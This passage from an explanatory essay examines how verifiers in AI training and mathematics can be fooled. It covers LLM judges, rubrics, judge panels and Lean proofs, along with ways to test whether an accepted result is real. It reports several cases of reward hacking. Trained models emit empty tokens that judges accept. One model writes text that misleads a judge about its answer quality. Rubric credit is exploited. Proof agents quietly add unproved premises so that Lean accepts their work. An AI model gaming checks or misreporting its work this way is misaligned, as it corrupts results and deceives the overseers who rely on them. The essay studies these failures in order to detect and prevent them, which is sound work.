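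They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach grew with √(ln M), as predicted, even when random noise reversed a third of the votes. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. As in the 2022 experiment, the gold model took the place of people. The researchers selected among existing answers instead of training a language model.

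### Rules reject right answers, and judges accept empty ones

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers compare rule-based checkers directly with language-model judges. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers to questions from four datasets and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

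When rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of right answers. Stronger models had more of their right answers rejected, because they solved problems whose answers can take many forms.

Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid in which a small language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the hybrid and 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. On science questions, the hybrid led by 3.6 points. These gains are the best argument for judges in these experiments, because the rules alone had left correct answers unrewarded.

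A hybrid accepts whatever either part accepts, so it has all of the judge's false acceptances. When Huang and colleagues trained the judge on labelled examples, it became more accurate on a fixed set of answers but a worse source of reward. After about 450 updates, the training reward rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct fell. The model trained on this reward had learned to submit single symbols or meaningless text, and its accuracy eventually collapsed.

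The original judge did not cause such a collapse, but in a separate test it accepted about a quarter of answers that consisted of empty symbols. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training was too weak to find this flaw. If so, the successful hybrid run gives little indication of what would happen with a stronger model.

Much larger judges had the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave language models responses with no content and asked whether they were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average acceptance rate was 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. In a training run with such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the same empty phrase.

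The exponential-weights model predicts this outcome whenever the judge accepts the empty phrase more often than it accepts honest attempts.

### Hardening a judge

Developers can train a judge to reject the tricks they know about. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes judges trained on unfinished responses labelled as incorrect, and Gupta and Joshi report that the judges accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses. But nobody had used these judges in a training run.

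Gupta and Joshi also cover a study with a stronger test, which involved training. Five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The researchers then searched for inputs that the judge wrongly accepted and trained it to reject them. The average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses on two datasets happened again. But when the researchers repeated the search on the retrained judges, they found new inputs that the judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

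Even so, the hardening may be enough in practice. An exploit that passes 31% of the time spreads only while honest attempts pass less often, so it is mainly a danger on hard problems. The study tested only one pairing of model and judge, so it is unclear how well the method works against a stronger optimizer.

A judge can also give its verdict immediately, without first writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that such judges were much harder to mislead. When they trained against one, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted, and there was no collapse. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

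### Judges lose accuracy as the answers improve

A judge with no reference answer accepts a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger models. The earlier figures, 32% for a weak model and 83% for a strong one, come from *Variation in Verification* (2025). In that study, language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and other models judged the solutions.

If such a judge never rejects a right answer, most of the answers it accepts from the weak model are right when more than 24% of that model's answers are right. For the strong model, the threshold is 45%. But the strong model is right more often, so its accepted answers may still be more reliable overall.

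Hard problems are the main concern. The judges rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If they also accepted 83% of wrong answers to the hardest problems, J = τ − f would be 0.51 − 0.83 = −0.32, and training would push a model towards wrong answers. The published averages do not show whether the 49% and 83% rates apply to the same problems.

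The study compared different models, so it does not show how a judge's accuracy changes while a single model trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a more direct case, in which a fixed reward model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as reinforcement learning continued. In another experiment with step-by-step scoring, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the model's answers without changing their meaning, so much of the gain had come from wording.

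The judge can also change during training. To avoid running a separate judge, Dash and colleagues had a model grade its own answers against checklists. The same parameters produced the answers and the verdicts, so training could raise the reward by making the model a more lenient judge. The model's accuracy on instructions that a program can check fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 updates. Dash and colleagues stabilized training by including labelled examples for the judge and penalizing it for approving everything. When the judge and checklists stayed fixed, learned rewards alone raised accuracy on the same benchmark by up to 11.1 points.

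### Rubrics can fail in two places

A rubric breaks a vague question about quality into smaller ones that a judge can answer more reliably. Averaging many verdicts also reduces noise if their errors are not strongly correlated. But an answer can fail on the most important criterion and still earn a high reward. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for a warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 2 points for each of five easy criteria. An answer without the warning can earn 10 of 15 points, while one with the warning and two of the easy criteria earns only 9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this trade-off as a source of reward hacking and considers groups of criteria that must all be met.

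*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates a judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the judge's verdicts.

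Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if all three leading models rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
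| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Some of the rise could have occurred without any exploitation, because the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the new credits as a model runs out of real improvements. But the weak judge's reward kept rising after the three models' reward had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its earlier gain, while the model trained with the strong judge improved until the end.

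The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, did not state the required point, or addressed the general topic without making the specific claim.

Using a strong judge did not solve the second problem. When the three leading models compared answers from before and after training using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions. When they compared overall quality without the rubric, they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

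Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could mislead. They did not test this explanation by changing the weights. They also ran each setting only once, and the judges that preferred the original model were language models too. The experiment therefore shows that asking the same judges in two different ways can give opposite results, but human readers would be needed to decide which is right.

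Several projects try to prevent such exploits or detect them early. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each step so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases to see when models exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 updates, and that an AI agent reading the training logs flagged all six runs.

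### Judges that reason before grading

A judge that works through an answer step by step before scoring it should be harder to fool than one that scores it immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions with no reference answers. They trained small judges to imitate gold scores from 0 to 9 given by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then trained language models against those judges for up to 1,200 updates.

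The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with the gold judge before they were used to provide rewards. A value of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
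| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict whether a model would learn to exploit it. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed best, but the model trained against it still learned to exploit it. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline.

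The rising gold scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the successful runs and found that the model had stopped doing the tasks and was instead writing text that misled the judge about the quality of its answer. The gold judge accepted this text even after the researchers had rewritten the judge's instructions several times to prevent it. Gao and colleagues had warned about this manipulation, and the model that produced it had only 8 billion parameters.

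The same model also misled a second OpenAI judge, GPT-4.1, in a different format. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the model won 89.6% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. Models that started from two other base models scored lower.

The safest judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment gave its verdict without reasoning, but it only had to compare a final answer with a reference. The judges in this experiment had to assess whole answers on their own, so the two results need not conflict. Neither experiment shows that one design is better in general. This experiment does show that a stronger judge cannot certify a training run if the optimizer can also find answers which that judge wrongly accepts.

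### Nine judges and two independent votes

A panel of judges from different companies might protect against the weaknesses of any one judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, Kohli used the majority label from 100 people as the reference.

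The judges tended to be wrong about the same items. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this is 2.18. No number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

On 1,000 items from the main dataset, the nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On the other two datasets of this kind, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

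More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli obtained a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, on a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better, so the result is not limited to one kind of question. But human annotators often disagree about what such sentences mean, and some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. The correlation could also differ for judges that check long proofs or programs.

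A panel can still help against an exploit that works on only one of its members. But nobody in this experiment was trying to fool the judges, so it does not show how often one exploit would work on several of them. The model that Liu and colleagues trained did mislead two judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, but both come from OpenAI.

### Letting a model choose what to check

A learned model can also point to a possible error and leave the verdict to a more reliable verifier. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to do this for short biographies. The critic names one claim in a biography that is likely to be wrong, and an external tool checks it against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is wrong, and the model that wrote the biography earns it if the claim is right. Both models learn from the result, so the critic adapts as the writer's mistakes change.

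The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | Share of stated facts that were correct | Fact checks used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | none |
| A fixed reward model | 72.3% | none |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | about 439,000 |
| Checking the fact that the critic names | 88.9% | about 77,000 |

The critic never gives the verdict, so it can't get a bad answer accepted by praising it. A bad answer can still pass if the critic fails to name the fact that is wrong, so the critic must be able to find the writer's errors even as the writer improves. The method also needs a way to check the critic's claims that doesn't rely on either model. For biographies this was Wikipedia, and in a second experiment, on programming, it was running the code on a test the critic proposed. No such check exists for the tone of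 a letter or the taste of a short story, so a learned judge's verdict is still the only one available.

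## Where the presumption changes, and how to test a particular result

Acceptance by a proof checker is strong evidence that a surprising result is a discovery, while acceptance by a language-model judge is weak evidence, so the presumption has to change somewhere between the two. One view is that it changes where sound checking ends. Another is that there is no fixed line, because the odds of a discovery depend on how plausible the result was beforehand and how often the verifier errs under optimization pressure. One could also hold that the presumption changes wherever the specification stops matching the intended criterion, which can happen with any verifier.

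### A line where sound checking ends

On this view, people should presume that a surprising result is a discovery when a proof kernel, an exact calculation or an equivalence solver accepts it, and an exploit when tests, benchmarks or judges accept it.

The best argument for the view is that an unsound verifier's false acceptance rate f depends on the search. KataGo's network seldom misjudges ordinary games, but it misjudged nearly every game against the passing adversary. A sound checker has no false acceptances, so a person can rely on it without knowing anything about the search.

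Some mathematicians already act this way. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes formal proofs as letting mathematicians build on a result wherever it appeared. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow, published three results with Lean proofs but held back a related one because its Lean verification had not finished.

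Real checkers have bugs, as the Collatz "disproof" showed, though defenders of the view can require checks by two up-to-date kernels. A more serious objection is that under the rule, we would presume far too many correct results to be exploits. Most published mathematics has been checked only by human readers, and most of it is right. Even a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers deserves trust on a task where three candidates in ten are right. Sound checking is therefore enough to justify a presumption of discovery if the statement is the intended one, but it isn't necessary.

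### No fixed line, only odds

The odds view applies the formula for the chance that an accepted candidate is right, without drawing a line in advance. It also explains why proof checkers seem special. Suppose that before anyone checks a result, one person gives it a chance of one in ten of being right and another gives it one in 10,000. If a judge with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05 accepts the result, their estimates become 67% and 0.2%, so they still disagree. If a proof checker with the same τ and f = 0.000001 accepts it, their estimates become 99.999% and 98.9%, because τ/f is now so large that their initial disagreement hardly matters.

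Critics can object that nobody knows p, and that a fixed rule is harder to bend because someone who hopes for a discovery can assume a high prior. But a fixed rule depends on the same estimates without stating them. Anyone who trusts a kernel and distrusts a test suite has already judged that f is small for the kernel and large for the test suite. It is better to measure f on the optimizer's own outputs.

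### A line where the specification departs from the intention

Many of the clearest exploits involved no checking error. The tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents won under the tournament's rules, and a prover that exploits contradictory assumptions has a valid proof. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, describes the match between a statement and its intended meaning as the one weak link in the chain of trust, and this is the step the language model performs. The match may be getting less reliable. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, warns that AI-written definitions and statements tend to misrepresent the mathematics more often than human-written ones.

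However, some false acceptances have nothing to do with the specification. For example, judges instructed to accept only correct answers accepted empty phrases. People also often notice a mismatch only after examining a particular exploit, so the view is more useful for explaining what went wrong than for deciding what to presume beforehand.

The odds can account for both of the other views. Let c be the share of wrong candidates that pass because the checker errs, and m the share that pass because they meet a specification the designers did not intend. If the two rarely coincide, f is about c + m. For a judge, c is usually larger. For a proof kernel, c is tiny and nearly all of f is m. If m is one in a thousand, lowering c from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes f, so reading the statement is a much better use of time than checking the proof with another kernel.

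### Verifiers do not form a single order

One verifier is better than another in every respect only if it is at least as sound, at least as complete and at least as close to the intention. Few pairs meet this condition. In the work of Amrollahi and colleagues, for example, requiring proofs was sounder than testing but would have rejected far more programs that were probably right. One of their formal specifications also allowed a useless program that a single unit test would have caught.

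What people want from a verifier depends on its use. Discussing how to design a secure checker for Lean proofs, Rute (2025) wrote that a few false negatives would be acceptable but false positives would not. Someone collecting training problems might prefer the opposite. Verifiers can also check different properties. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician and former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation in an interview that a journal judges whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, while Lean checks only correctness. Lean will accept a valid proof that 17 plus 18 equals 35, even though the result is not interesting.

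The order in the opening table is a reasonable guide, though, for judging a surprising result that a verifier has already accepted. Completeness matters little here. Cutting τ from 0.9 to 0.2 divides the odds by 4.5, but raising f from one in a million to 0.3 divides them by 300,000. However, m can change the order, since a kernel checking a badly written statement may be a worse guide than a good set of tests.

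### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects people to find more errors.

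About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weaker evidence for formal checking than it appears, because the same error led to all three withdrawals. If errors fell on manuscripts at random, a single error would hit one without Lean code about 55% of the time.

The Lean code also doesn't always state the main theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses this on his Xena blog in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The main theorem is missing from the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code. For instance, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked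 the main result" would be wrong for about 13% of these theorems.

If the presumption changed where sound checking ends, people would have to presume that every manuscript without Lean code is an exploit, which is hard to defend. Even if all 14 revised manuscripts had been wrong as first posted, the known errors would affect 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That figure is a minimum, because experts have not reviewed all the manuscripts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already noted that the correctness of research-level proofs written in ordinary language is hard to establish without expert review.

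The number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the share of published results that are wrong. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so results appeared for about 9.3% of them. If each problem counts as one candidate and a wrong result had a 1% chance of surviving OpenAI's own checks, the bound f/s implies that at most 11% of the published results are wrong, however hard the problems were. If the chance was 10%, the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out. The presumption for an unformalized manuscript therefore depends on how strict those checks were.

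### An exponent that few expected

The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the number of arithmetic operations must grow with the size of the matrices. By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known upper bound from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4.

The upper and lower bounds behind this result needed different kinds of evidence. Exhibiting a method is enough to show that 9/4 is achievable. OpenAI's October argument was non-constructive, but explicit versions soon followed. Shpilka (2026) gave one in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, built an identity like Strassen's and obtained the bound by applying it repeatedly to blocks of a matrix. A new proof like this is better evidence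 than another reading of the old one, because a mistake in the old argument does not carry over to it.

The lower bound is the surprising part, and no example can establish it, because it concerns every possible algorithm. The evidence for it is mostly the Lean proof. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the formal statement is short. The statement defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The theorem is that the best achievable exponent is 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic).

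The manuscript's main theorem also allows division and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each matrix size. The formal statement includes neither division nor the bound for each size. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not help over infinite fields. However, only the written proof supports the bound for each size.

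Experts who had expected 2 might have given the answer 9/4 a chance of one in a thousand. If the kernel wrongly accepts only one false proof in a million, that low prior barely reduces confidence in the result. The remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and a short statement that uses familiar definitions leaves little room for a mismatch. All three views therefore favour a presumption of discovery.

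The same manuscript contained a surprising result that OpenAI had not advertised. While proving the lower bound, the model showed that a certain kind of network needs more than a fixed number of parts per input bit to test whether all the items in a list are different. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that this implies a similar bound for ordinary circuits of logic gates. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the first bound for a problem of this kind that grows faster than the length of the input. Lean had accepted the step, but a kernel does not assess whether an intermediate result is important.

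### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a Lean proof of it, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most errors found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, but 34 noteworthy deviations needed resolving.

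The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the steps in the classification. John Walter's 1986 work on the theorem assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always leads back to the same family. The agents found a counterexample to this assumption. Axiom consulted two experts and proved the theorem by another route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, stresses that the theorem was true all along and only the earlier proof was flawed.

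Peer review is therefore an unsound verifier of the property "this text is a proof of S", since a text with a false step stood for 40 years. In this case it was still right about the property "S is true". The 34 deviations are not enough to calculate f, which also depends on how many flawed papers referees rejected, but they do suggest how reliable accepted papers were. If each deviation came from a different article, fewer than 7% of the articles were affected, and none of the deviations invalidated the theorem.

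The agents also produced exploits. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that early in the project, agents repeatedly finished tasks by quietly adding an unproved premise. It compares this to proving that heavy lorries can cross a bridge by assuming that the piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid for the altered statements. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them.

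Such premises could not be left in the final theorem, because someone had to prove each one before the last step would go through. Any remaining mismatch has to be in the final statement and its definitions, which take about 5,600 lines. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

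His reasoning works only for some errors. The theorem is that every finite simple group matches one on the list. If a mistaken definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist without a kernel bug. But if the definition of an infinite family were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove. A separate formalization could expose that error. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, built models of 15 sporadic groups and eight infinite families and proved their sizes and simplicity. Proving that Axiom's versions are the same groups would test both sets of definitions.

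### Reading the statement that the verifier accepted

A verifier's acceptance supports only the exact statement it checked, so the quickest way to test a surprising result is usually to read that statement. In July 2026 an AI system produced a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, with a Lean file of 1,076 lines. Buzzard reports in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he took under five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Lean's main library, that it was the statement claimed, and that the proof compiled. Reading takes much longer when the concepts are not in the library. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

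Papers can help by listing what the formal proof leaves out. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) does so theorem by theorem. *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026) explains that its relevance to a larger conjecture depends on a property of the group that the Lean proof does not cover.

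Reading alone can miss contradictory or empty conditions. A lower bound of the form "every circuit that does this job needs at least so many gates" is trivially true if no circuit, as formally defined, can do it. To rule this out, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) formalized the step from networks to ordinary circuits and built, in Lean, a working circuit for every list size of at least 1, so the bound applies to circuits that exist.

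For other verifiers, the equivalent of reading the statement is reading the code that decides the score. On SWE-bench this means reading the list of tests, and on a leaderboard it includes checking which exact version of the model received the votes.

### Checking with an independently built verifier

A second verifier helps if it would probably have rejected a wrong result. Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs, assumes among other things that Lean's kernel is correct, according to Lean's package index, Reservoir. Switching on a second kernel, nanoda, weakens this to the assumption that at least one of the two is correct. The auditors at Go Check Yourself rebuilt OpenAI's 9/4 proof from its source files, and both kernels accepted it.

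How much a second verifier adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a search produces 100,000 candidates, of which 100 are right. Verifier A accepts 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, leaving 90 right and 999 wrong candidates, so about 8% of the candidates it accepts are right. Verifier B has the same rates. The table shows what happens if both verifiers always accept certain wrong candidates and all their other errors are independent.

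| Wrong candidates that always fool both | Right candidates that pass both | Wrong candidates that pass both | Chance that a candidate passing both is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 81 | 108 | 43% |
| 500 | 81 | 502 | 14% |
| 999 | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |

If the errors are independent, B's acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is right by 0.9/0.01 = 90. If A and B both always accept the same 100 wrong candidates, B accepts 108 of the 999 wrong candidates that got past A. Its false acceptance rate on those is about 0.11, so its acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 8. If B shares all of A's errors, its acceptance slightly lowers the odds, because B also rejects some right candidates.

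B's overall error rate is 1% in every row, so that rate does not show whether B is useful. The rate to measure is B's false acceptance rate on wrong candidates that A has accepted. Adding more verifiers with the same blind spot doesn't help. In the second row, 100 wrong candidates would pass any number of them, so the chance could never rise above 45%. Panels of language-model judges have this weakness.

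The table also assumes that the search does not aim at the blind spot. If an optimizer learned to fool both verifiers with a tenth of its candidates, the chance that a candidate passing both is right would fall to 0.8%. Separate bugs in two verifiers can have the same effect if an optimizer combines them, as in the Collatz "disproof".

Verifiers of different kinds are less likely to fail together. Lean caught the gap in Walter's proof that human readers had missed. A human reader can notice that a formal statement omits half of the original problem, which no kernel can do. The second verifier does not need to examine the search that produced the result. The proof about Gardam's lattice started from data found by a program that was tested but not verified. Lean rechecked the data, so a bug in the program could have wasted time but not produced a false theorem.

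A verifier also has to run on the result in question. DeepSeek's software recorded successes for theorems that had never reached the kernel. Submitting a few results known to be wrong reveals a checking system that accepts everything, but not one that wrongly accepts only certain kinds of results. The auditors of the 9/4 proof tested the checker for their own circuit proof with two such results, and it rejected both.

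### Trying fresh, renamed or harder inputs

An exploit usually depends on some detail of the original check, so changing that detail while keeping the task the same should make an exploit fail and leave a discovery intact. Renaming the trains was such a change in the logic puzzles that Helff and colleagues studied. For programs that store answers, fresh random inputs serve the same purpose if someone draws them after the program is final. If 300 fresh inputs produce no failure, the program probably fails on less than 1% of inputs of that kind. Such a test can easily miss a rare trigger, such as the single input 0 that broke the shorter power-of-two program.

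We can test a theorem the same way, on cases whose answers are already known. OpenAI's manuscript gives n^(9/4)/2, rounded up, as a lower bound on the number of multiplications and divisions needed to multiply two n × n matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices the bound is 12, so a known scheme with 11 would refute it. The best known schemes use 47 or 48, so the bound passes, but this is weak evidence because many false bounds would pass too.

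Harder inputs are useful for testing a result that comes from a graded score. For example, a longer search can reveal an error in a Go program's estimate that a short search missed. But some of KataGo's mistakes remained even after the longest search, so passing a harder check does not prove that the estimate is right.

### Looking for an irrelevant feature in common

Optimizers repeat whatever works, so an exploit tends to show up as the same feature in many accepted results. In the false proofs by DeepSeek's small model, that feature was the use of cardinal numbers, and in Axiom's project it was an extra premise.

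Discoveries can repeat too, because a good method solves many problems. The test is to remove the repeated feature and resubmit the result, or to add the feature to wrong results and see whether they now pass. If adding the word "python" makes a verifier accept wrong sums, the verifier is responding to the word rather than the arithmetic. It also helps to compare how often the feature appears among accepted and rejected results. A feature that is common in both groups may just be something the model often writes.

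Common features also show which results depend on the same argument. Two of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts used a construction from the third, so the three were one piece of evidence. An estimate of the collection's reliability should count independent arguments instead of papers.

### Measuring false acceptances on the optimizer's own outputs

The remaining test estimates how far to trust any surprising result from the same source. Someone draws a random sample of the results that the verifier accepted and checks each with a more accurate verifier. The fraction that fail estimates the share of accepted results that are wrong, without needing an estimate of p. If 50 results all hold up, that share is probably below 6%, and if 300 do, it is probably below 1%. In the Erdős study by Feng and colleagues, most of the accepted answers were wrong, so a sample of five would almost certainly have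 revealed the verifier's errors.

The sample has to be random. OpenAI's formalized manuscripts would be a poor sample of the whole release because a wrong proof cannot be fully formalized, so manuscripts with wrong proofs would tend to be among the unformalized ones. The sample also has to come from the current optimizer. Language-model judges missed far more errors from a strong model than from a weak one, so an audit of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

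During a training run, people can repeat the audit at intervals to see whether the share of wrong answers among accepted ones grows. That share barely changed in Zhang's experiment with weak tests, but the weaker judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment gave wrong credit increasingly often. No audit of practical size can rule out a rare exploit. If the surprising result is the only one of its kind, reading its statement and having someone prove it again in a different way is more informative than any average error rate.
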